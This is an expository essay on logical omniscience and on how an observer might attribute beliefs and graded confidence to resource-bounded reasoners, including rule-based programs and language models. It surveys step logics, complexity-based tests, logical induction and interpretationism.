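A rule-based agent that applies its rules until nothing new follows meets both conditions if it finishes in a fraction of a second and the observer checks it once a minute. The travel program fails the condition about procedure if the observer attributes to it everything that follows from its beliefs by repeated modus ponens, because it stops after two applications.

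The condition about time fails for an agent whose derivations never end, which can happen when its rules contain arithmetic. Suppose we remove the travel program's limit and let it derive whatever it can without waiting for questions. We also tell it that a bus leaves at minute 0, and that if a bus leaves at minute n, another leaves at minute n + 10. If it always applies the timetable rule first, it will list departures forever and never conclude that the bus takes the valley road, which is one step away. If it alternates between the timetable rule and its other rules, it will reach p4, but it will always have infinitely many departures left to derive. We would attribute all of those departures to it if we treated its beliefs as closed under its own rules.

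Alechina and Logan suggest adding a timeout. An observer who inspects the agent every ten minutes can treat it as believing whatever its procedure derives in ten minutes. These beliefs are not closed in the formal sense, because another ten minutes would add more conclusions. The timeout also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its hardware, because a faster machine derives more in the same time. That is an advantage if the observer wants to predict what the machine will do. Alechina and Logan consider it safest to assume no closure and to model every inference as a separate change of state.

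Soysal instead makes time part of the definition of belief. A system believes φ if and only if its algorithm, asked whether φ is true, would answer "Yes" within a threshold ε, which for a person is a few seconds. Soysal's example is Ola, who has never thought about the number 19,822 but can say at once that adding 2 gives 19,824. She can act on this sum when she needs it, so she already knows it. Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students, but she has no idea whether that number is prime and cannot make her decisions depend on whether it is.

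Following Stalnaker, Soysal lets ε vary with the context in which someone attributes the belief. For the travel program, we can count rule applications instead of seconds. If ε is two, the program believes exactly what it affirms. If ε is one, it does not believe p2, even though it would answer "yes".

Answering a question is only one way to act on a belief. In another of Stalnaker's examples, an experienced outfielder knows where the ball will come down for the purpose of catching it, but not for the purpose of saying where. Soysal therefore allows "Yes" to stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if φ and its other beliefs were true. An observer who only asks questions would miss the outfielder's knowledge of where the ball will come down.

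### Dating each belief

On Soysal's account, Ola knows the sum before she works it out. In step logics, by contrast, an agent believes a conclusion only after deriving it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's *Reasoning situated in time I* (1990) gives each belief a time step, and inference rules produce the beliefs at each step from those at the step before. Suppose the travel program had no limit, kept its conclusions, and reasoned without waiting for questions. It would believe its five formulas at step 0, then come to believe p1 at step 1, p2 at step 2, p3 at step 3 and p4 at step 4. Whether it believes that Ana misses her train would depend on when the observer asks. The actual program gets no further than step 2 and goes back to step 0 for each new question.

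Jago's logic for rule-based agents also counts one step for each rule the agent fires. It distinguishes what the agent can believe after a given number of steps from what it must believe by then. The symbol ◇ means "after some choice of the next rule" and □ means "after every choice". In the example here, B means "the agent believes" and D means "the premium customer gets a discount on the iBook". The agent can derive D in two steps but is certain to have derived it only after three. So at the start, ◇◇BD and □□□BD are true, and □□BD is false.

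Each rule the agent fires adds one belief, so an observer who knows its initial beliefs and how many rules it has fired knows how many beliefs it has, but may not know which ones. Jago also proves that if two runs start from the same state and diverge, both can continue until the agent has the same beliefs in each. The agent's reasoning strategy therefore affects what it believes by a deadline, but a poor early choice never puts a conclusion permanently out of reach. The proof covers agents that never forget or revise anything, so this guarantee does not extend to an agent that has to discard a premise to make room for a conclusion.

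Ho Ngoc Duc's doctoral thesis, *Resource-bounded reasoning about knowledge* (2001), describes what an agent can derive within a given time. Kⁿφ means that if someone asks the agent about φ, it can reliably derive "yes" within n units of time, and K∃φ means that it can do so in some finite time. If one rule application takes one unit, a version of the travel program without a step limit satisfies K¹p1, K²p2, K³p3 and K⁴p4. The actual program satisfies K²p2 but not even K∃p3, because waiting longer for an answer doesn't give it more steps.

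Duc's logic does not allow for such a program. It assumes that when an agent's quicker methods fail, the agent uses a general theorem prover, which can eventually prove any theorem of the agent's system. Soysal finds this assumption too strong even for people, who may know a mathematical truth from an expert without being able to prove it. Duc's notation also does not specify how large n can be before the agent no longer counts as already knowing the statement. Soysal's threshold ε sets this limit for a given context.

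### Counting only case splits

Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, analyse an approach that sorts beliefs into levels by the effort they require. In their account, level 0 contains the beliefs that are explicit in the knowledge base, and each higher level adds conclusions drawn from the one below. One would expect p1 to appear at level 1, p2 at level 2, and so on. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque's work on tractable inference belongs to the same line of research.

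The formal definitions give a different result. They treat each rule as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or", so p0→p1 becomes "not p0, or p1". Even at level 0, the system performs unit propagation as often as it can. Whenever it has a basic statement, it deletes the opposite of that statement from every clause. Since it has p0, it deletes "not p0" from the first rule, which leaves p1. It then deletes "not p1" from the next rule, which leaves p2, and it obtains p3 and p4 in the same way. The travel program therefore believes at level 0 that Ana misses her interview, and the level would still be 0 if the chain had a million rules.

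Level 0 also contains statements that the program cannot produce. "If the bus does not take the valley road, there is no snow on the pass" is the same clause as p0→p1. The system also believes any clause that adds alternatives to one it already has, such as "Ana misses her interview, or the museum opens on Mondays".

Each additional level lets the system reason by cases about one more question. Chen and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base that contains three statements: Sally's father is Frank or Fred, if he is Frank then Frank is rich, and if he is Fred then Fred is rich. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich, but unit propagation alone doesn't show this. At level 1 the system may consider every possible answer to one question, such as who Sally's father is. Whether he is Frank or Fred, one of the two is rich, and any other answer would contradict the first statement. In general,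 a system believes a statement at level k + 1 if there is a question such that, whatever the answer, the system would believe the statement at level k after learning it.

For any fixed level, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time what the system believes, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. If the level and the number of possible questions can both vary, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is harder than unlimited classical reasoning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the need to make the best use of a limited number of case splits. In the worst case, then, an observer may find it harder to work out what such a system believes than to work out everything that follows from its belief base.

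Chen and colleagues argue that limiting effort by level is easier to understand than stopping a classical reasoner after a timeout. They also cite experiments in which small levels were enough for Sudoku and Minesweeper. Levels are a good measure of effort for a system that can chain rules with little computation but needs much more to reason by cases. But the travel program has trouble with long chains and never reasons by cases, so the level of a belief does not predict the program's answers.

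### If every obvious step counts

According to the well-known "collapse argument," which Soysal takes from the philosophers Bjerring and Skipper, belief cannot stop partway along a chain of inferences. Suppose a system believes anything that follows from its beliefs by one application of a standard rule. The travel program affirms p2 and p2→p3, so if it believes both, it believes p3. It has also stored p3→p4, so it believes p4. With a complete set of rules, a finite series of such steps leads to any logical consequence, so a system that satisfies the principle for every rule is logically omniscient. A system that misses any consequence of its beliefs must therefore miss an obvious one somewhere.

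The principle is appealing because someone who believes the premises of an obvious inference but not its conclusion seems irrational. Artemov and Kuznets observe in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014) that even the most complex inference almost inevitably consists of simple steps. They conclude that no qualitative account can keep agents rational without making them omniscient, so an account must measure how much reasoning each conclusion takes.

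Bjerring and Skipper replace "believes" with "will come to believe if it goes on reasoning". On their account, a system can come to believe any trivial consequence of its beliefs in a few steps of reasoning. Suppose p2, p3 and p4 form a chain in which each statement follows trivially from the one before. A system that believes p2 is one step from believing p3 and two steps from believing p4. The number of steps grows along the chain, so a system can believe the first statement without yet believing the last.

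This stops the regress, but Soysal objects that it attributes too little. If you believe that it is raining and that it rains only if the streets are wet, you can immediately say that the streets are wet. Soysal thinks you believed this before anyone asked, because the belief explains your prompt answer. But the two premises and the ability to combine them would explain it equally well. This is certainly why the travel program answered "yes" to p1, because nothing in its memory represented p1 before the question. Soysal's view therefore depends on counting readiness to act on a statement as believing it, but some people reserve the word "belief" for what the system has already worked out.

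A more basic problem with "will come to believe" is that the travel program discards p2 after every question, so it won't reach p3 however many questions it answers. A program that kept p2 would reach p3, but it would be a different program.

Replacing "believes" with "may come to believe" has other problems. In an earlier logic of Duc's, an agent who knows A and A→B may come to know B after some effort. Artemov and Kuznets point out that, with one further assumption, this agent may come to know every propositional tautology, so the logic has moved omniscience from what the agent knows to what it could come to know. The logic also doesn't specify how much effort is required. It therefore treats tic-tac-toe like chess, although many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe and nobody has found a strategy that guarantees this in chess.

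Soysal's better answer is that a statement may be easy to reach from what a system believes but not easy to reach overall, because reaching the premises also takes effort. p3 is one step from p2, but p2 takes two steps, so p3 takes three and exceeds the program's limit. Soysal proposes a similar constraint for conjunctions. If a competent agent would affirm φ within i units of time and ψ within j, it would affirm "φ and ψ" within i + j + k, for some small k. The agent may therefore believe two statements but not their conjunction.

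This answer implies that a system may not believe some consequences of its beliefs that we would expect a competent reasoner to believe. It can also acquire beliefs without learning anything new, by keeping an intermediate result that it used to discard. This seems acceptable, since storing p2 changes the travel program's answers about Ana's train.

### Putting a price on knowledge

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), Artemov and Kuznets propose to measure omniscience with complexity theory, which studies how the resources required to solve a problem grow with its size. They compare the length of the claim that an agent knows F with the difficulty of proving F. In the 2014 paper, Artemov and Kuznets give two versions of the test:

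- A theory of knowledge passes the weak test if, whenever it implies that an agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the claim.
- It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct a proof of F from the claim.

The length of the claim matters because the claim is supposed to contain enough information to establish F. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone know it was true. By contrast, a proof assistant's formal proof of the Four Colour Theorem contained everything a computer would need to check it.

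The usual possible-worlds logics fail both tests, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. In these logics, the formula for "the agent knows F" is □F, which is only one symbol longer than F, and □F is valid whenever F is valid. If such a logic passed the weak test, every propositional tautology would have a proof only polynomially longer than the tautology. This would imply that NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Passing the strong test would imply that P = NP, which means that we could efficiently solve any problem whose solutions we can efficiently check. Under the same assumptions, Duc's "may come to know" operator also fails the weak test, because it adds only a fixed number of symbols to F, however hard F is to prove.

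Artemov and Kuznets then introduce a logic whose claims have the form "the agent can learn F in n steps", where a larger n makes the claim longer. Learning an axiom takes one step. Learning a formula by modus ponens takes the steps for both premises plus one more. If we treat the travel program's five stored formulas as axioms, p1 takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps, p2 takes 5, p3 takes 7 and p4 takes 9, which is the number of formulas in the full derivation of p4. If we measure a proof by the number of formulas in it, this logic passes the weak test, because a claim about a long derivation must itself be long. A logic passes the strong test if its claims also specify how the steps fit together and which axioms they use, because an algorithm can then reconstruct the proof from the claim.

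Treating the stored formulas as axioms goes beyond the framework, because Artemov and Kuznets consider only knowledge of a theory's own theorems and leave the consequences of particular premises to future work. The tests also evaluate the observer's theory, not the system it describes, so a theory could pass them and still imply that the travel program can learn something in a billion steps. The tests do rule out a theory that lets an observer attribute knowledge of a hard theorem with no more effort than knowledge of an easy one.

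### What complexity can say about a single answer

Aaronson suggests asking which families of questions a person can answer efficiently, but this approach faces its own version of the regress. If someone knows how to compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently, she presumably also knows how to compute f(x) + g(x) and f(g(x)) efficiently. This raises the question of whether she could compute everything if we kept combining her methods.

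In 1965, Alan Cobham gave axioms for the efficiently computable functions. They start with simple functions such as addition and multiplication. They also allow one function to use another's output, and a limited number of repetitions of a function whose output is never longer than its input. Exponentiation is not a starting function, because writing down the result can require exponentially many digits. The smallest set of functions that satisfies these axioms is exactly the set computable in polynomial time. Someone could therefore apply the axioms forever without obtaining, for example, a method for perfect chess on boards of any size, which Aaronson notes is provably beyond polynomial time.

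Closure is harmless here because each axiom keeps the running time polynomial. For example, a polynomial-time method that calls another polynomial-time method still runs in polynomial time. Modus ponens does not preserve a fixed limit on steps, because adding one step to a two-step derivation exceeds a limit of two. Polynomial time is therefore also far too generous a limit for the travel program. The number of rule applications needed to follow a chain grows only in proportion to its length, so the family of problems is easy by that standard, yet the program fails on every chain longer than two. Aaronson's approach correctly implies that the program does not know how to follow chains in general. But the program does get p2 right, and the approach does not determine whether it believes p2.

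Aaronson admits that single questions are a problem, partly because each belongs to many families of questions. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to a family that people find very hard, telling whether a large number is composite, and also to one they find very easy, telling whether a large number ending in 0 is composite. Whether someone knows the answer depends on whether she has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it.

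Worst-case results also describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the question, but any single question has a fixed size. Perfect chess on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is a constant, the theory does not formally rule out perfect play by anyone who knows the rules. Aaronson replies that such enormous constants are rare enough in practice that we can treat results about growth as explanatory until someone shows otherwise. He thinks complexity theory solves the problem of logical omniscience in the limiting case where questions grow without bound, but he does not claim that it has come close to solving the whole problem.

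A hard family of questions can also contain easy ones. Recognising tautologies is hard in the worst case, on standard assumptions, but a system can confirm that there either is or isn't snow on the pass by matching a simple pattern. A system may also have stored the answer to a hard question. Artemov and Kuznets note that one can teach a child a strategy for never losing at tic-tac-toe without explaining why it works. One correct answer to a hard question therefore doesn't show that the system derived it, nor does one failure on an easy question show that the system lacks the relevant information.

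Complexity results are more informative about a system's answers to many questions than about a single answer. An observer who claims that a system knows the prime factors of any number she might choose implies that it can factor quickly, and nobody has found a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. The fastest method Aaronson describes takes roughly 2^(∛n) steps for a number with n digits. If she repeatedly multiplies large random primes and the system names the factors every time, she has good evidence that it has either a new method or access to her primes. This inference assumes that factoring is hard for typical products of large primes, which is a stronger assumption than that it is hard in the worst case.

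Theorems of this kind don't establish whether the travel program believes that Ana misses her train. The program affirms p2 but not p3 because its designer set the limit at two, and the only way to discover that is to read the code or ask the program about chains of different lengths.

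## What does a reasoner believe about a claim it has not yet settled?

The travel program answers "I don't know" about both Ana's train and the museum, although it is only one step short of an answer about the train. A more informative system that ran out of steps after reaching p2 might report an 80% chance that Ana misses her train. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, though it seems a sensible thing to say about an unfinished calculation.

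### Why probability theory requires certainty

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The program's five stored formulas together imply p3, the claim that Ana misses her train. A system that is certain of all five must therefore be certain of p3, however many steps the derivation takes.

The same thing happens with mathematical claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in classical logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. Anyone who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, they must be certain that it isn't. Either way, they can't give the claim a probability of 10%, as most people would before calculating the digit.

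Probability theory works well for uncertainty about things a reasoner hasn't observed. Someone who knows exactly what a computer program does may still be unsure of its output because the input depended on a coin toss she didn't see. She has to look at the coin to find out, and Bayes' theorem describes how she should change her mind when she does. But if she knows the input and just hasn't worked out what the program does with it, she can find the output by thinking, without observing anything new.

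Suppose a reasoner starts with no information about a digit of some number, learns from a partial calculation that it is odd, and then finishes the calculation and gets 7. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) describes the middle stage for a much later digit, and remarks that the five odd digits feel equally likely at that point.

| What she has worked out | Probability that the digit is 7 | Probability that it is even |
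|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this digit | 10% | 50% |
| It is odd | 20% | 0% |
| It is 7 | 100% | 0% |

Each row is reasonable given what she has worked out so far, but ordinary probability theory allows only the last row, even before she starts working.

The usual defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. Suppose a reasoner who has not calculated a particular digit sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If the buyer has already calculated the digit and found that it is a 7, the reasoner is certain to lose 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker can do this by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can be sure of avoiding a Dutch book.

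Some earlier authors, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, suggested relaxing the rule about A and B until someone has proved that A implies B. But on its own, this doesn't settle what the probability should be before then, so it would allow 99% for the digit as well as 10%.

### A market in unproved claims

Logical induction keeps the Dutch book argument but limits the bookmaker's computing power. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson describes it as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

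The reasoner's beliefs are prices that change from day to day. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share on day n. A price of 10 cents means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 10% that day. The reasoner has to write its prices down explicitly, because Garrabrant and colleagues want to separate what it already knows from what it could infer with more computation.

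A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

A trader is a program that takes all the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. If its orders change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, it must do neither at some price in between.

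Each day, we value a trader's holdings in every world that is still possible. A world makes each sentence true or false, and it is still possible if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the prover's list true. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and possible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Prices that satisfy this criterion form a logical inductor.

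Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The prover proves the sentence on day 20. By day 19, the trader has spent $9.50 and could in principle lose all of it. From day 20 onwards, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. The price therefore violates the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover establishes "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader that bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would only price provability. Valuing shares by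 possible worlds lets unprovable sentences have probabilities above zero and makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such theorem prover. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, limits how much each can lose, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit.

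### Learning before the proof arrives

The criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents per cycle forever. These limits obey the laws of probability. The limit is $1 for every theorem, and strictly between $0 and $1 for every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

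A reasoner could easily get theorems right eventually by pricing everything at $0 and changing the price to $1 whenever a proof appeared. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, and running the program for long enough proves it. Their theorem is that the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs arrive later and later. If the price kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and repeat this forever without risking more than $1 at a time.

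Unlike accounts that tie belief to derivation, logical induction allows a reasoner to be 99% confident of a claim whose proof is far beyond its current resources. If the reasoner acts on that confidence, an observer who looked only for derivations would miss the belief.

For other claims, no method available to the traders can pick out a group that is true more or less often than a fraction p. The theory implies that the price of such claims approaches p. *Logical Induction* gives the example of the claim that the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far too long to write out. The positions have to grow quickly because otherwise a trader could calculate the digit in the nth claim by day n and bet on it. If digits this distant are unpredictable, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. MIRI, the institute where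 Garrabrant and his colleagues worked, had found simple methods for learning what is provable and others for learning frequencies like this one, but the two had seemed incompatible.

### Two reports at two budgets

A logical inductor can change the probability it assigns to a sentence every day, so we can't say how strongly it believes the sentence without specifying the day. Step logics also date beliefs, but their beliefs don't come in degrees. Suppose a system that must answer at once says there is a 10% chance that a digit is 7, then says 100% after calculating it. Under ordinary probability theory, at least one report must be a mistake, because the system observed nothing new in between, but under logical induction both can be correct for their own stages. An observer who averaged them would get 55%, a probability the system may never have assigned.

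The probabilities a system reports at a single stage of its reasoning can conflict. If it gives each of the ten possible values of a digit a probability of 13%, a trader can sell it one share in each value for a total of $1.30 and will have to pay out only $1, because only one value is correct. A logical inductor learns to avoid this for any efficiently listed series of sets of claims in which exactly one claim per set is true. An observer can check a language model's stated probabilities for the same fault.

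A logical inductor's current price for a claim also approaches the price it expects to have later. If it gives the digit a 10% chance of being a 7, it should expect to end up at 100% with probability 10% and at 0% with probability 90%, which averages to 10%. A single jump from 10% to 100% is therefore no cause for concern. But if a system's probabilities for claims like this regularly rose from 10% to an average of 30% with more computation, its early reports would be too low in a way it could have learned to correct.

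Choosing a cut-off to turn these degrees into plain beliefs would be a mistake. Before the calculation, the reasoner is 90% confident that the digit is not 0, 90% confident that it is not 1, and so on up to 9. An observer who counted anything above 85% as a belief would attribute ten beliefs to it, exactly one of which must be false. If a system assigns an 80% chance to Ana missing her train and replies "I don't know", its reply is true in one sense, but she would have wanted to hear the 80%.

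### Limits on what an observer can conclude

Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Krueger note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory of logical induction puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. An observer therefore can't use the theory to tell whether a system has had enough time to settle a particular question.

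Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every theorem and every confidence level below 100%, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. We could search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a confidence level that its price failed to stay above after the calculated day. One of the searches would succeed, because an unprovable sentence's price settles below $1.

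The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day. So even if an observer somehow knew that a system was a logical inductor, she couldn't conclude that its report on a given day was reasonable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also acknowledge in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't select what to reason about.

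A system's calibration record does not show how much it has worked out about a claim. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 10% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 10% are true, and similarly for other probabilities. A program that has never calculated a digit of π and always gives a 10% probability that a digit is 7 can be as well calibrated on those claims as one that has studied millions of digits. A system can even be well calibrated while reporting 80% for claims it has already proved. Suppose only 60 of the 100 claims that it rated at 80% are true. If it also reports 80% for another 100 claims that it has proved, then 160 of the 200 are true, which is exactly 80%.

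A poor record can be misleading too. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is assigned a different distant digit of π. All the claims in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give every claim 50%. But if the block of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated.

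An observer who knew the algorithm still might not be able to find the reasoning behind a price. Garrabrant and colleagues say that how their logical inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price results from the trades of many programs and need not correspond to any derivation that the observer could follow.

### Treating the answer as random

A simpler approach is to treat the output of an unfinished calculation as random, like the roll of a ten-sided die. Critch and Krueger write that past models of limited reasoners have tended to do this, and they consider it a fallacy because it confuses uncertainty with randomness. They quote Russell and Wefald, who treated computations this way in a 1991 book but admitted that, without satisfactory axioms for limited agents, their results had only a heuristic basis.

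Both approaches give 10% for a single distant digit, but they can differ when calculations are related. Suppose two programs calculate the same digit of π by different methods. If we model each output as a separate roll of the die, the model gives them a 10% chance of agreeing, although they are certain to agree. A modeller who knows about the connection can add it by hand. A logical inductor eventually learns such connections if an efficient program can list them. The logical induction criterion also implies, without a separate assumption, that the inductor ends up treating digits as if they were random when no efficient method can predict them.

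MacFie also stresses that whether a proof exists is not random. He proposes to score methods for assigning probabilities and choose the best one that fits within a given limit on computation. One suitable score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If 100 of 1,000 claims about digits are true, reporting 50% every time scores 0.25 and reporting 10% every time scores 0.09. A method that calculated every digit would score 0, but it might exceed the limit. With a larger limit, a different method may be best, so on this approach too the right probability depends on the available resources.

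The scores, like complexity results, are informative only about whole families of questions, because a method could have stored the answer to any single question. So whether 80% was a good estimate for Ana's train depends on whether we group that question with others about late buses or with other three-step derivations. MacFie counts this choice among the sources of subjectivity in such probabilities.

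## Can an observer assume rationality and then correct for limits?

Most of the theories discussed so far require an observer to know what a system has stored or how it reasons, but interpretationism requires only knowledge of the system's behaviour. It holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict what it does, assuming the system is rational. The view's best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

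Davidson considered how an interpreter could learn to understand a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker says a certain word whenever it snows, the interpreter can translate it as "snow" only if she assumes that the speaker usually gets the weather right. Under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should assume this in general, by treating a speaker's beliefs as mostly true and mostly consistent.

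### Dennett's predictive strategy

Dennett developed a similar idea into a method for predicting behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. Jago quotes it from Dennett's 1987 book of that name. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
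4. Predict that it will pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

In the second step, Dennett attributes to the system a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Suppose an observer applies this to the travel program. Its purpose is to give travellers correct answers, so it ought to want to tell Ana the truth. Its five stored formulas imply that she misses her train, so it ought to believe that she does. The observer predicts that the program will answer "yes" when asked whether Ana misses her train, but it answers "I don't know".

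The observer can't drop the assumption of rationality. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and desires to the agent, so the attributions are useful only if some standard connects them to what the agent should do. But a standard of perfect rationality can mislead the observer. The program affirms p2 and the rule p2→p3, so a perfectly rational program would believe p3, and its "I don't know" would have to be a lie, perhaps meant to make Ana miss her interview. This explanation fails once the observer adds p2 to the belief base, because the program then answers "yes", which a program trying to mislead Ana would have no reason to do.

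Goldstein and Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to the definition that Smolin and Wilder quote from them, it is correct to attribute beliefs and desires to a system if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it has them and is rational. The definition does not specify how accurate the predictions must be. If we suppose that the travel program believes its stored formulas and reasons perfectly, we predict three of the five answers in the original table, but we predict all five if we suppose instead that it can take only two steps from those formulas.

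Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman also want the attributed beliefs and desires to be coherent and fairly simple. They doubt that any such set predicts the behaviour of a language model as a whole, since the same weights behave very differently in different conversations. An observer may do better with a single instance.

### Mistakes that have reasons

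If a system believes every relevant truth that its experience has made available, its false beliefs are hard to explain. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised the case of a newspaper vendor who gives a customer the wrong change. Dennett replied that if this was a slip, such as a miscalculation, no belief or desire explains it and we shouldn't look for one.

Jago accepts this reply for the vendor but not for the chess player who runs out of time before he finds the winning line. Dennett's strategy predicts that the player will make the winning moves every time. The vendor probably couldn't say why he gave the wrong change, but the chess player can explain why he lost. He might have found the moves with more time or the ability to look further ahead. The strategy leaves out this reason for what he did. Jago makes this objection in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, which he marked as a draft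 and the University of Nottingham's repository lists as not peer reviewed.

The same strategy predicts that any first-year student who wants to give correct answers will do very well in her logic exam. It also implies that someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory believes all its theorems.

Dennett partly answers this by distinguishing belief from opinion. Belief comes in degrees and follows Bayesian rules, while opinion is either assenting to a sentence or not. Someone might then believe a theorem without having formed an opinion about it. Jago replies that people can base their assent on their beliefs only if they can see that those beliefs support the sentence, and that otherwise they are guessing. Bayesian rules also don't help with unfinished reasoning, since they require logical omniscience.

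An observer could instead ask what she would believe in the system's position. Jago tests this with an expert chess player whose novice opponent makes a legal but bad move. The novice presumably thought it was the best move available. Given the rules and the position, the novice ought not to have believed this, and the expert would not have believed it in her place. Putting oneself in the other's position therefore works only if both have similar abilities. The observer of the travel program can easily follow three rules, so she would expect it to answer "yes" about the train.

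Jago contrasts the novice with a player who makes a bad move because he thinks his opponent's queen can move only one square at a time. That player would keep making such mistakes however long he had to think, because he has a false belief about the rules. The novice knows the rules and how to apply them, and more time might be enough to prevent her mistake.

### Revising downwards

Dennett proposed starting from the assumption that people are perfectly rational, meaning that they believe everything their beliefs imply and have no contradictory beliefs, and then revising downwards as circumstances require. Jago objects that, without a method for making these revisions, the observer is only removing beliefs ad hoc. He considers three possible methods.

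Hintikka suggested in 1975 that we could measure an agent's logical competence. An ordinary logician notices crude contradictions but misses subtle ones, so we can model her as treating some contradictory situations as possible when she wouldn't notice the contradiction. She then fails to believe some logical truths. In Rantala's formal version, "every" and "some" work like draws from an urn whose contents can change between draws.

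Jago objects that such an agent still believes every propositional tautology, and that her beliefs without variables are still closed under logical consequence. The travel program's statements contain neither "every" nor "some", so it would believe that Ana misses her interview however low we set its competence. He also objects that an agent's competence varies by topic. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can have beliefs in that area that took very long arguments to reach, and still miss much shorter arguments elsewhere. A logician may even prove a difficult theorem and then struggle with a corollary that looks simpler.

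Another method is to start with the beliefs of a perfect reasoner and use Fagin and Halpern's awareness filter to keep only those the agent can work out within its limits. Jago asks why we wouldn't then use those limits to define belief directly. Assuming perfect rationality adds many beliefs that the filter then removes.

The third method is to remove beliefs with long justifications. We draw a network of which beliefs support which, count the steps from each belief to the nearest set of basic beliefs that supports it, and discard the beliefs that are too many steps away. This works well for the travel program if we know its belief base. Removing everything more than two steps away leaves p1, p2 and the five stored formulas.

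Jago repeats his point about the mathematician here, since a single cut-off for all subjects would remove either too much or too little. He also argues that an observer often can't tell which network to draw. Suppose she knows only that the program believes p0, p1 and p0→p1. It may have derived p1 from the other two. But in classical logic p0→p1 also follows from p1 alone, so perhaps someone told the program that the bus takes the valley road and it derived p0→p1 from that. If p1 is a basic belief, p3 is two steps away and the program believes that Ana misses her train, but if the program derived p1, p3 is three steps away and the program doesn't believe it.

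### Building up from assent

Jago proposes instead starting with a small set of beliefs and adding to it. The resulting set must lie between the judgements the agent has made and its commitments, and must include only what the agent could assent to with the time, memory and other resources it has.

The word "could" matters because people believe many things they have never considered. One of Jago's examples is the belief that a chair will not move as one sits down on it. Nobody assents to this while sitting down, but anyone would if asked.

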